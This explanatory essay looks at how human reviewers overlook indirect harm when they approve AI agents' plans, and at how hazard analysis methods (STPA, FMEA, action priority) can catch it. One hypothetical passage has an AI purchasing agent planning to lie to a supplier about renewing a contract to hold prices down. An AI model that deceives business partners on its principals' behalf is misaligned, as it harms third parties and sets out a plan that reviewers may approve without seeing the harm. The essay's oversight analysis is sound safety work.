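# Hazard analysis as a check on indirect harm in AI plans

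## Why indirect harm passes an intuitive check

A common safeguard for AI systems that act on their own is to have a person approve their plans first. The system lists the steps it proposes and carries out none of them until a person, called the reviewer, has read the list and agreed. The reviewer's power to stop the plan at this point is called a human veto.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to reduce missed appointments. The agent proposes to score every patient on how likely they are to miss a visit, double-book the slots of those with the highest scores, and send reminders through an outside messaging company. A reviewer with other plans waiting reads this one, finds nothing that feels wrong, and approves it. The reviewer has used an intuitive check, which means judging a plan by whether it feels wrong, without tracing its consequences.

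The plan could still hurt people. When both patients in a double-booked slot turn up, one of them waits or goes home, and the patients with high scores may well be those who struggle to get time off work. Someone who goes home unseen may not come back, and a tumour may grow for another year before a doctor finds it. The messaging company now holds a list of who attends which clinic, and the list could leak. These are all indirect harms, which reach their victims as side effects, through other agents, or after several causal steps.

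Hazard analysis refers to written procedures for finding how a system or plan could lead to harm before it does. The argument for applying it to AI plans starts from the claim that people often miss indirect harm when they judge a plan by intuition. Psychologists have been testing versions of that claim since the early 2000s, and their evidence is good on some points and thin on others.

### Harm as a by-product

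In 2002 the psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron asked people to compare pairs of actions that did equal good and equal damage, but one did the damage directly and the other indirectly. In one pair, an official who runs a transplant database wants to break the rules and keep a former alcoholic, Mr. Y, from getting the next liver. The official can do this directly, by lowering Mr. Y's priority score by 20 points, or indirectly, by raising everyone else's by 20 points. In another, a zookeeper can stop a parasite directly, by poisoning the five species of animals in which it breeds, which wipes them out, or indirectly, by poisoning the parasite with a chemical that also wipes out five species. Participants could say that one action was more wrong or that the two were equal, and they tended to say the direct one was more wrong. Across eight such scenarios and 54 participants, the effect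 size was d = 0.70, meaning that the average answer was 0.7 standard deviations from "equal" in the direction of judging direct harm worse.

Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the liver and zoo tasks with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 American online workers, having registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand. Both groups leaned the same way as the original participants, but less strongly. When the researchers pooled the new data with the old, the effect was 0.47 for the liver and 0.46 for the zoo. The original result raises those pooled figures. The effects were 0.55 and 0.41 among the Hong Kong students alone, and 0.24 and 0.36 in the much larger American sample. The preference is real, but in the liver task most of the American participants did not share it. Their means and standard deviations imply that about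 55 percent called the two ways of passing over Mr. Y equally wrong, while about 30 percent thought the direct way worse and 15 percent the indirect way.

People's leniency toward by-products also extends beyond matters of life and death. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) gave 95 students pairs of stories in which someone commits an offence either as a means to a goal or as a foreseeable by-product of pursuing it. The students rated the by-product version less wrong for offences including ocean pollution, theft and cheating. For about half of the twelve offences, including heroin use and cannibalism, the ratings did not reliably differ. But when participants had to choose the worse of the two versions, they tended to choose the means version for all twelve.

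### Harm through other people

In 2005 the drug maker Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which then raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept manufacturing the drugs but did not raise the price itself. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment modelled on this case and two more using other kinds of business decision. In each, some participants read only a version in which the company did the harm directly, some read only an indirect version in which it sold to another firm that did the harm, and a third group compared the two. The researchers made the indirect version more harmful every time.

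| Case | Direct version | Indirect version | Unethical, 1 to 10, seen alone (direct / indirect) | Side by side, −5 to 5 (above 0: indirect is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | Company raises price from $3 to $9 a pill | Buyer raises price to $15 | 6.85 / 5.05 | 0.94 |
| Toxic land | Developer does 40% of the clean-up, then builds | Buyer cleans up nothing, then builds | 7.09 / 5.80 | 1.17 |
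| Coal plant | Company's cuts to controls add 25% to pollution | Buyer's cuts add 75% | 6.92 / 5.21 | 2.81 |

People who read only one version were harder on the company for the smaller, direct harm, while people who compared the two were harder on it for the larger, indirect harm. A reviewer normally reads one plan at a time, with no direct version of the same harm to compare it to, and these are the conditions in which people were more lenient about indirect harm.

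The lenient participants could be defended on the grounds that a company selling a drug may not know what the buyer will charge, and cannot control it. To test this, Paharia and colleagues gave 518 Kentucky residents one version each of the drug story, all with a final price of $9. The direct price rise scored 7.45 for unethical behaviour and the plain sale 5.85. The score was 6.35 when the story added that the company knew about the coming price rise, and 6.62 when the other firm was only a contractor that had agreed to sell at $9 on the company's behalf. Knowledge and control therefore explain perhaps half of the gap between the direct rise and the plain sale, and the rest remained even when the other firm was acting for the company. In a smaller experiment, 43 people rated all four versions together. They excused only the plain sale, where it was unclear what the company knew, and treated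 the other three alike.

These are ratings of other people's ethics, but a veto is a decision, and only one of the experiments came close to measuring decisions. It asked 743 people how likely they would be to hire a cleaner at $7 an hour, or a cleaning firm at $6.50, when a worker needed about $8 to stay out of poverty. Those who saw only the firm were somewhat more willing to hire (3.61 against 3.05 on a 0–10 scale), but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is reasonable to guess that leniency in judging carries over into approving, but the support for this is modest.

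### Greene's explanation and its critics

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who took part in the drug-price research, has proposed a mechanism that would explain much of this. It grew out of the trolley problem, a set of dilemmas in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people approve of hitting a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. Most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge into its path, although this also kills one person to save five.

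John Danaher's *Joshua Greene's Modular Myopia Hypothesis* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) explains Greene's hypothesis that people represent an action as a branching plan. The trunk starts with a bodily movement and includes each event necessary for reaching the goal. Side effects sit on branches. A fast, emotional process checks the trunk and sets off an alarm if there is harm on it. It does not check the branches, because every action has a great many side effects and following them all would take too much effort. In the footbridge case, using the man's body to stop the trolley is part of the trunk, so the alarm goes off. In the switch case, the death is on a branch. A slower, deliberate process can consider the branches, but it weighs harms against benefits and raises no alarm.

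The hospital plan shows what this would mean for a reviewer. Its trunk runs from the scores to the double-booking to fuller clinics, and none of these steps harms anyone. The harms, the patient who goes home and the leaked list, are both on branches.

Greene also thinks the alarm evolved to restrain people from planning violence themselves, since violent members of a group would have invited retaliation. He cites experiments in which people reacted strongly when they simulated violence, such as hitting someone's leg with a realistic fake hammer, but not when they watched others do it. If Greene is right, a reviewer reading a machine's planned steps will probably feel less alarm than if the plan were their own, even at harm on the trunk.

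Danaher doubts the evolutionary part. He suspects that Greene may have gone back through the literature for results that fit it, and he wants further tests before believing it. The trunk-and-branches account could still be right, since people could have such an alarm whatever its origin.

Bammel (2024), in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, challenges a deeper assumption, that the fast and slow processes belong to separate modules in the brain. Greene's best evidence for this is that patients with damage to one brain region make more cost-benefit judgments, while patients with damage to another make fewer. Bammel answers that this shows only that each region contributes something to one kind of judgment. It supports two independent modules only if one already assumes that each mental ability has its own place in the brain. Bammel leaves open whether the brain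 is modular. A looser theory, in which two overlapping networks contribute in different proportions, could survive the criticism.

One variant of the trolley problem raises a further difficulty. The side track loops back, so the trolley stops only because it hits something heavy there. Greene puts events on the loop on a secondary branch, which the alarm cannot access, and uses this to explain why many people approve of diverting the trolley even when the heavy thing is a man. But DeScioli and colleagues cite an experiment by John Mikhail in which 52 percent of participants called the diversion impermissible when the man's body stopped the trolley, compared with 38 percent when a heavy object stopped it and the man merely stood in front of the object. An alarm with no access to the loop would not explain this difference.

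Cushman and Young (2011), in *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, offer an account that needs no specifically moral rule about side effects. They gave 20 people a set of moral dilemmas and another 20 the same stories with the moral stakes removed. For example, a driver who knocks a climber off a cliff road in the moral version knocks off a rock in the harmless one. Even in the harmless stories, people thought a character intended an event more when it was a means to the character's goal than when it was a side effect (2.88 for means and 4.03 for side effects, on a seven-point scale where 1 is "very much"), but they saw no difference in how much the character had caused it. Judgments of cause mattered for the distinction between doing something and letting it happen.

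A second experiment, with 500 participants, fits this reading. Participants still rated by-product harm more mildly when the harm was intended but did not happen. They no longer did so when the harm was accidental. The effects were small, about 0.3 points out of 7 for harm that was intended and did happen. On this account, people judge side effects more mildly because side effects seem less intended, as they do in ordinary life.

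If Cushman and Young are right, the reviewer's intuition depends on how far someone meant to do harm. That is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding whether to approve a plan, because the patient in the double-booked slot waits just as long whether or not anyone intended the delay.

Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, still suspects that sensitivity to side effects reflects the limits of the mind rather than a moral truth. His earlier theory combined this sensitivity with an aversion to using bodily force on someone. He now calls that theory incomplete, partly because it does not cover non-violent cases such as the transplant list and the cancer drug. He thinks the most promising successor is a theory of learning in which people come to feel good or bad about a kind of action from how it turned out in the past. Such feelings would be a fair guide to judging whether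 to hit someone but a poor guide to scoring patients, because few reviewers have ever seen scoring go wrong.

### Failing to notice and choosing to discount

A reviewer can approve a harmful plan because they never think of the harm, or because they see it but give it too little weight because it is indirect. All of the experiments so far concern the second problem, because the researchers spelled out the harm. Participants read that five species would die out or that the pill would cost $15. The hospital reviewer was not told of any harm, and had to think without help of the patient who goes home unseen.

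The best evidence on whether people fail to notice side effects comes from *Side effects may include* (Rodriguez, Oppenheimer and Otterbring, 2025). In its first study, 95 people rated the effectiveness of six policies, such as paying teachers a bonus for higher test scores, and of their own solution to a seventh problem. They then wrote down two good and two bad consequences of each and rated everything again. Ratings fell by an average of 0.2 points on a five-point scale, although the researchers had supplied no new information. Participants had thought of consequences such as teaching to the test themselves, so the drop suggests that many had left them out of their first ratings.

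A later study with 270 participants tested whether any second look makes people more critical. Ratings fell by 0.21 among those who listed consequences, by 0.04 among those who simply rated the policies twice, and by only 0.01 among those who thought about how to put the policy into practice. Many conscientious reviewers do what this last group did when they go through a plan asking whether it will work, and it did not make the participants any more critical.

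Having someone other than its author review the plan did not help much either. Listing consequences lowered ratings by 0.19 points when 181 people rated their own solutions to everyday problems, and by 0.28 points when 113 others rated solutions from that pool. The two groups did not differ reliably on a matched set of solutions. In the first study, neither scores on a test of reflective thinking nor people's own accounts of how carefully they think ahead predicted who would lower their ratings. With 95 participants, that is a weak test, but it gives no support to the idea that hiring thoughtful reviewers would solve the problem.

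These findings don't prove that people fail to notice indirect harm. The effects are small, the stakes were hypothetical, and most of the consequences were policy drawbacks, such as stress for teachers, rather than serious injuries. A lower second rating could also reflect discounting, if someone was dimly aware of the drawback from the start and took it more seriously after writing it down. The method also picks up only consequences that participants can think of themselves. A reviewer who doesn't know how the messaging company stores its data could list consequences for an hour and still miss the leak.

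One of the drug-price experiments supports the same conclusion as Rodriguez and colleagues, though it concerns motives. Paharia and colleagues suggested to some participants that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity. Participants who considered this before rating how unethical the company's behaviour was gave it 5.42, while those who considered it only afterwards gave it 4.40. Both groups found the motive about equally plausible, but they had not raised it themselves.

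### When people do condemn a side effect

A well-known finding by the philosopher Joshua Knobe seems to contradict much of this. Knobe told people about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. In the wording that *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reproduces, the chairman answers "I don't care at all about harming the environment" and goes ahead. Roughly 80 percent of adults say he harmed the environment intentionally, according to *Intensity of Caring About an Action’s Side-Effect Mediates Attributions of Actor’s Intentions*. If the programme will instead help the environment, and the chairman cares just as little, only about 20 percent say he helped it intentionally. Participants also blame him for the harm but give him little praise for the help. Psychologists call this asymmetry the side-effect effect. It has held up in many later studies,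 including *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, in which people also answered faster when the side effect was harmful.

Knobe compared a harmful side effect with a helpful one, whereas Royzman and Baron, and Cushman and Young, compared harm as a side effect with harm as a means. People can therefore consistently think that the chairman meant to damage the environment and that a chairman who damaged it to make the money would have been worse. Still, Knobe's result limits how far people can be said to discount indirect harm, because they do not simply accept it once they know of it. Even in the drug-price experiments, the company that sold to a harsher firm scored between 5 and 6 out of 10 for unethical behaviour.

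The chairman story also makes the harm very hard to miss. Before the decision, a vice-president says plainly that this one decision will cause the harm, and the chairman dismisses it out loud. An AI's plan for filling clinic appointments is unlikely to include such a statement. If people react so readily to a side effect that someone points out, a good part of the danger in an intuitive check probably lies in harm that goes unmentioned.

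### Asking the same questions of every step

Hazard analysis addresses this by not letting the reviewer's feelings decide where to look. The analyst asks a fixed set of questions about every step of a plan, including the steps that seem harmless, and writes down the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations build a structured review of consequences into their procedures. Their own simple prompt, which covered only two good consequences and two bad ones, still changed people's ratings. In the engineering methods, the analyst asks narrower questions and follows each answer to further consequences. A written chain of consequences does not by itself stop reviewers from discounting indirect harm, and how they should use it when deciding whether to veto a plan is a separate problem.

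An analyst can trace harm in two directions. Working forward means starting from a cause and asking what follows. For the hospital plan, the analyst might ask what happens at the double-booking step if the scores are wrong, then what happens to a patient with a wrong score, and then what that patient does next. This covers every step on the list and can turn up harms no one had in mind. But an analyst who takes one cause at a time will tend to miss harm that occurs only when two things go wrong together.

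Working backward means starting from a harm and asking what would have to be true for it to happen. The analyst might write "a stranger learns which patients attend the HIV clinic" and look for ways that could happen. For example, the messaging company might keep old reminders and someone might steal an employee's password. Neither would be enough alone, but an analyst working backward considers them together. This method has gaps too. People who look at a diagram of causes with whole branches missing tend not to notice that anything is absent. The method also covers only the harms someone thought to list, so someone has to decide which harms to list before the analysis can begin.

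## Choosing the losses and the boundary before the analysis starts

The example for all three engineering methods is an invented plan. An AI agent buys drugs for a group of 12 hospitals, which get one injectable antibiotic from two suppliers and keep a 30-day stock of it. The agent proposes to drop one supplier, cut the stock to 7 days, and spend the savings on nurses.

No step in this plan involves a patient, and the visible effect is more nurses on the wards, so a reviewer relying on intuition would probably approve it. Tracing its consequences takes a method, and before any method can begin, someone must decide who the plan affects, which outcomes those people refuse to accept, what belongs to the system, which of its states are dangerous, and how far ahead to look.

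### Who could lose what

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a procedure for making the first two decisions with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the newest of the three methods. The analyst first identifies the stakeholders, such as users, operators and customers, and they state what they value. The analyst then turns each value into a loss, an outcome the stakeholders find unacceptable. If an airline values having a usable fleet, the matching loss is a wrecked aircraft. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same step to define losses for a calendar assistant.

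The obvious stakeholders in the purchasing plan are the patients and staff of the 12 hospitals and the managers who pay for the drugs. Patients at other hospitals that buy the same antibiotic also have a stake, and so do people who will need antibiotics years from now. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that doctors use heavily. If this antibiotic runs short and doctors turn to the ones they normally hold in reserve, those may stop working sooner. Between them, these groups might name three losses:

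- **L1:** A patient dies or suffers lasting injury.
- **L2:** A patient goes without planned treatment, such as an operation.
- **L3:** An antibiotic stops curing infections that it used to cure.

None of these mentions a supplier, a stock level or the AI. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep parts and causes out of the losses, so "brake failure" would not qualify, and to write down any loss they exclude on purpose. Here that would include the income of the supplier that the hospitals drop.

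### What belongs to the system

Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. In one of their examples, a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material, and whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city's location, but they can control whether the plant releases the material, so the release is the hazard.

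The system boundary separates what the analysis covers from what it treats as surroundings. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing it around whatever the designers have some control over. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the example of builders repairing a roof. The builders can put up fences on that roof to stop workers from falling, but not on the house next door.

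The people who run the 12 hospitals control the orders, the storerooms, transfers from one hospital to another, and the rules that wards follow when a drug runs low. They do not control the suppliers' factories. A boundary around the things they control gives at least two hazards:

- **H1:** The hospitals hold less of the antibiotic than their patients need before the next delivery (can lead to L1, L2 and L3).
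- **H2:** The hospitals take supplies of the antibiotic that patients elsewhere need (can lead to L1 and L2).

Depending on a single supplier is a possible cause of H1. Leveson and Thomas leave causes for later steps, because an analyst who names one this early may overlook the others. H2 could arise if the agent responds to a failed delivery by placing emergency orders with every wholesaler it can find, since a group of 12 hospitals can outbid a small clinic.

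Suppose someone draws the boundary around the purchasing department instead. The system is then contracts, deliveries and a budget, and the hazards that come to mind are late deliveries and overspending. A stock of 7 days no longer looks low, because 7 days is the new target. The analysis now leaves out everything that happens on a ward when the drug runs out. A doctor may choose a weaker substitute, or one hospital may keep its last boxes while another has none. The new nurses work on the wards too, but the reviewer will still count them in the plan's favour because the agent put them in the proposal, and so will compare a benefit on the wards with risks in the purchasing office.

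An analysis with a narrow boundary can still count harm to the patients, because losses can lie outside the boundary. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in the United Kingdom, places local landowners and emergency authorities outside its boundary, but its top-ranked loss includes death or injury to third parties.

Leaving people off the loss list does more damage. If L1 and L2 covered only "a patient of the 12 hospitals", H2 would lead to neither loss. An analyst could then follow every later step carefully and never have a reason to ask who went without the drug when the agent bought it up.

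### How far ahead to look

The time horizon can hide harm in the same way. If deliveries stop for 20 days, a hospital that started with 30 days of stock still has 10 days left, but one that started with 7 has gone 13 days without the drug. An interruption like this might happen once in several years, so a three-month trial of the plan would probably show savings, new nurses and no harm.

Other effects take longer. The supplier that lost the contract might stop making the antibiotic, leaving the hospitals without a second source. Resistance can build up over many years. A sensible rule is to look as far ahead as the slowest loss on the list, which here is L3. Predictions that far ahead are rough, but an analyst who stops at the end of the budget year effectively leaves out L3.

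### Moving the moral judgment to the list

Deciding which losses to list is a value judgment. An engineer can estimate how likely a 20-day gap in deliveries is, but has no special authority on whether patients in another town should count or whether a postponed operation belongs on the same list as a death.

The choice of losses is easy to overlook in aviation, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues point out that there is no such agreement about harm from AI. One of their analyses covers a system that warns doctors of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in premature babies. It lists four losses: death or injury of the baby, lost time, damage to the doctor's reputation, and loss of the patient's privacy. A group of parents might well have left out the doctor's reputation and added something else.

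Who defines the losses affects which harms the analysis can find. Leveson and Thomas say that a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder, but they also allow management, government regulations or customers to define the losses for a given analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists six losses to a company from its use of an AI agent, including stolen intellectual property, lower productivity and legal trouble. The paper is a demonstration, and it notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as a threat to national security. A company that considered only the six listed losses could trace every consequence correctly and still find only harm to itself.

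In hazard analysis, people therefore make the moral judgment before they consider any plan, by deciding calmly and in writing which outcomes they refuse to accept. Instead of asking whether a plan feels wrong, they then ask whether it could lead to one of those outcomes, which is mostly a factual question.

Choosing the losses first helps the analysis account for indirect harm. In the drug-price experiments, people judged harm more or less leniently depending on how it was caused. A properly written loss doesn't specify a cause, so L1 covers a patient who dies because a supplier's factory burned down as fully as one who dies from a wrong injection.

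Managers can also apply the same list of losses to every plan the agent proposes. If they wrote the list before they knew how much a plan would save, they had less reason to let the savings influence what they included.

Writing down the losses and exclusions makes it easier to hold someone responsible for what is missing. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) discusses a calculation that minimises the cost of textiles and recommends a different factory without accounting for labour. The omission is deliberate if the designer knew that the factories differed in this respect, and careless otherwise. Someone who leaves a value out on purpose may be using the calculation to justify a bad decision. A written list gives outsiders something to check, although it cannot prove what the writer knew.

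### Wrongs that nobody listed

Suppose the purchasing agent also plans to assure the supplier that the contract will continue, although the agent is about to drop that supplier, to keep the price down until the last delivery. This step harms no patient. A reviewer who read it would probably recognise the lie and object, but an analyst who worked only from L1, L2 and L3 would find nothing. On this step, the intuitive check does better than the analysis.

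The hospitals could add "we deceive a business partner" to the list, but only once someone has thought of it. Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise the hazards as later steps reveal new ones, and there is no good reason to treat the losses as more fixed. The hospitals can add a loss after reading a plan with little damage, but if they delete one because a popular plan would cause it, they give up most of the benefit of writing the list in advance.

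A list made calmly and with plenty of time can still be incomplete. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) studied business students who were choosing a summer internship. The students had a week to list everything that mattered to them, and the researchers encouraged them to consult other people. They then saw a prepared list of 29 aims and ticked the relevant ones. The 28 who finished ticked 14.8 on average, but had thought of fewer than half of these themselves. They rated the aims they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of. They gave only 2.9 to a decoy the researchers had added, so they were not rating everything as important.

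These students were listing their own aims. People who list the losses for 12 hospitals have to judge what matters to patients they have never met, so they will probably miss more.

The same researchers tested remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They had new business students list their aims in choosing a degree programme. Students given a blank page listed 9.2 aims on average, while those given headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" listed 12.7. Showing people a few sample aims did not reliably help. Asking them to add more worked better when they were also warned that important aims were missing. The hospitals could easily use both ideas by putting headings such as "patients elsewhere" and "patients in ten years" on the page and telling participants that their first list is almost certainly incomplete.

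They could also ask people from outside the organisation. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied software that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for welfare benefits. STPA analysts usually consult insiders such as designers and managers, but this team worked with four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office, which handles citizens' complaints, and two people from civil society organisations. One of the ombudsman's researchers raised the possibility of out-of-date records, which could lead a caseworker to refuse benefits to someone who qualifies. A civil society participant questioned what the software's incident reports contained, and the team then considered how repeated errors might go uncorrected. Nobody could have found these problems by reading only the city's public register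 of algorithms.

The study is weaker evidence about losses than about hazards. The participants mapped the system, the researchers did the rest of the analysis, and nobody took part as a benefit claimant. De Troya and colleagues end by asking who has a say in what gets documented.

Involving more people and using more prompts also makes the lists longer. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) lists 145 losses for 20 stakeholders of a system that recommends trails, and 1,159 hazards that could lead to them, all found with help from a language model. The team said it would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as sending people into ecologically sensitive areas. But reviewing every hazard for one minute each would take more than 19 hours. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, because people find it harder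 to see what is missing from a long list. Grouping is probably the better choice for the hospitals, as long as someone keeps the full list and checks that no group of patients is missing from the short one.

### What is unsettled for frontier AI

The purchasing agent has one job, which the hospitals know, while frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, can do many jobs for many customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of Oxford, lists the unresolved problems at each stage of managing the risks of frontier AI.

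How to draw the boundary is still unsettled. A single company may build a model and sell products based on it, and its customers may retrain the model for a different industry. Analysts have no standard way to list everything such a system depends on, or to say who is responsible where two companies' parts meet. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a problem that established risk management is not built for. A harder question is whether anyone can draw a useful boundary around a highly capable AI at all.

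They class the neglect of affected people differently, as a failure to put accepted advice into practice. Standards already call for broad consultation, but organisations have few systematic methods for it and underuse those they have. The same goes for misuse, since developers know they should consider uses they did not intend, but most organisations do not systematically list them.

People who agree on which losses to prevent must still decide how much risk of each to accept. American aviation authorities set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. AI developers more often set thresholds for what a model can do, which are a poor measure of how likely it is to hurt anyone. Ziosi and colleagues consider such thresholds poorly suited to harms that performance tests do not reveal, such as violations of fundamental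 rights.

There is no settled way to find the risks either. Databases of past AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent the cases that attract publicity, and they cannot contain events that have never happened. Developers also tend to assess a model early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built it into widely used products. The developer of the purchasing agent's model could hardly have written down H2 without knowing that the model would be used to buy antibiotics. The hospitals do know how they use it, so they need their own loss list even if the developer has already made one.

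## Working forward from each step: failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part of a machine or each step of a plan, asks how it could fail, and follows the consequences forward. The method comes from US military reliability work and dates from 1949, when the US armed forces set out the procedure in a document. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) also settles on 1949 and notes how much the histories conflict. Some accounts put the origin in the late 1950s, and the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide to the military procedure, credits NASA, which did not exist before 1958. Carmakers took up the method in the 1970s and hospitals in the 1990s.

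### Filling in the worksheet

The analysis starts with a team whose members know different parts of the process. For the antibiotic plan, it might include a buyer, a pharmacist, a storeroom worker and a ward nurse. They first list the steps. The agent proposed only three (drop a supplier, cut the stock, hire nurses), but carrying them out also means ordering and paying, so the team adds those too.

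The team then writes down how each step could fail, and traces each failure twice, once to its effect on the spot and once to its effect on the whole system. Next come the cause and any safeguard that already exists. Five rows of the result could look like this:

| Step | How it fails | Effect on the spot | Effect on the whole | Cause | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one supplier | The other cannot supply the full amount | Deliveries fall short | Patients go without the drug | Factory already at capacity | Software compares orders with confirmed quantities |
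| Cut stock to 7 days | Records show boxes that are not there | One hospital runs out early | A dose comes late while another hospital sends boxes | Staff take boxes without logging them | Monthly count by hand |
| Order the drug | Delivery over a week late | Storerooms are empty | Wards postpone operations, and a patient may die of an infection | Breakdown at the factory | Software flags a missed delivery |
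| Pay the supplier | Invoice paid twice | Budget is short until the refund | Other purchases wait | Supplier sends the invoice twice | Software compares invoice numbers |
| Hire nurses | Too few people apply | Posts stay empty | Wards get less help than planned | Shortage of nurses | Monthly vacancy report |

A delivery eight days late would inconvenience only the purchasing office if the storerooms held 30 days of stock, but with 7 days of stock they would be empty before the lorry arrived. The agent's proposal included the 7-day stock level and the single supplier, but a reviewer could read both without thinking about a late delivery.

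Next, the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, with 10 the worst. The correction sheet to the car industry's handbook, the Japanese Standards Association's *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2020), has a useful rule for severity. A manufacturer's team rates the effect at its own plant, at the plant it ships to and for the end user, and keeps the highest of the three ratings. The hospitals could do the same for the purchasing office, the ward and the patient. A late delivery might score 3 for the office but 9 for the patient, who could die, so the team would record a 9.

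Finally, the team changes something and rates the row again. Prevention lowers the frequency rating, and better checks lower the detection rating. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, points out that severity is harder to change and that changing it usually requires a different design, such as keeping 21 days of stock instead of 7. A delivery eight days late would then be a nuisance again, and its severity might drop from 9 to 2.

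### A row for every step

An FMEA team has to write an entry even for dull steps such as ordering and counting boxes, and in this plan the most dangerous failure is in one of the dullest steps.

The columns for effects matter just as much, since in the experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, listing consequences, rather than thinking about implementation, made people more critical. A team that asked only how each step could fail would be thinking mostly about implementation. Tracing the effects makes the team consider how the late lorry affects the patient.

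A team can list every step in its table and still miss an obvious failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, followed two English hospital teams that analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher who shadowed staff on the wards saw the same main steps that the teams had mapped. But of 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years, nine were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine involved doses that patients never got.

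Twenty-two reports are not many, and staff report only some of what goes wrong. Still, not giving the drug is about the simplest way the step "give the drug" can fail. Engineers often use a standard set of prompts for each step: it does not happen, it happens at the wrong time, it stops partway, it produces the wrong result. The first prompt would probably have led the team to list missed doses. Two teams can analyse the same process and list different failures, so such prompts may also make a worksheet depend less on which team fills it in.

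### How a double payment outranks a death

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so teams need a way to decide what to deal with first. Traditionally, they use the risk priority number (RPN), the product of the three ratings, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. Some hospitals still use it. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study from October 2026, used RPNs to rank what could go wrong with tissue samples on their way from surgery to the laboratory.

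With invented but plausible ratings, the antibiotic plan comes out like this:

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice paid twice | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |
| Delivery over a week late | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Records show missing boxes | 5 | 3 | 6 | 90 |
| Supplier cannot meet the full amount | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| Too few nurses apply | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

A team working down this list would fix the accounts software before doing anything about the empty storerooms. A one-point difference in a single rating can also change the order. If someone had rated the frequency of double payments 7 instead of 8, their RPN would have been 105, and the late delivery would have come first.

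The ratings are ranks, which cannot meaningfully be multiplied. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed", partly because it uses ranks as if they were quantities.

The English hospital teams' frequency scale shows how large the distortion can be. A rating of 5 meant once every six months, 8 meant once a month, and 9 meant once every three or four days. Going from 5 to 8 multiplies a failure's frequency by six but its RPN by only 1.6, and going from 8 to 9 multiplies the frequency by eight or nine but the RPN by only 1.125.

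A team could fix the frequency scale by using real rates, but severity has no natural unit. To multiply it by anything, the team would have to decide how many double payments are as bad as one death. Rating a double payment 3 and a death 9 treats the death as only three times as bad, which nobody on the team would defend.

Shebl and colleagues describe further defects, drawing on work by Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, so very different failures often have the same RPN. The effect of a small disagreement about one rating also depends on the other two. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the RPN if the other ratings are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

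A team can also lower the RPN without protecting anyone. Suppose the hospitals bought a better alarm for missed deliveries, and the team lowered the detection rating from 4 to 2. The RPN would fall by half, to 54. The wards would still run out on the same day unless the extra warning helped someone find the drug elsewhere, and the plan has removed the obvious alternative source.

### The 2019 replacement

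The American and German car industries dropped the RPN in 2019. Their trade bodies, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the VDA, had published separate manuals with mismatched rating tables, which confused suppliers who sold to both industries, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023). The two bodies agreed on a single handbook. A team using it looks up its three ratings in a table to find an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low.

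*FMEA Risk Analysis on the Basis of Action Priorities* (Panyukov, Kozlovskii and colleagues, 2022) sets out what each action priority level requires. When the priority is High, the team must either improve the safeguards or record why the present ones are good enough. The team should do the same when the priority is Medium, and may do so when it is Low.

The handbook's table is designed to give the most weight to severity, then to frequency, and the least to detection. In Barsalou's example, one failure has severity, frequency and detection ratings of 10, 6 and 2, and another has 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the table gives a High to the first, which could kill someone, and a Low to the second, which customers would hardly notice.

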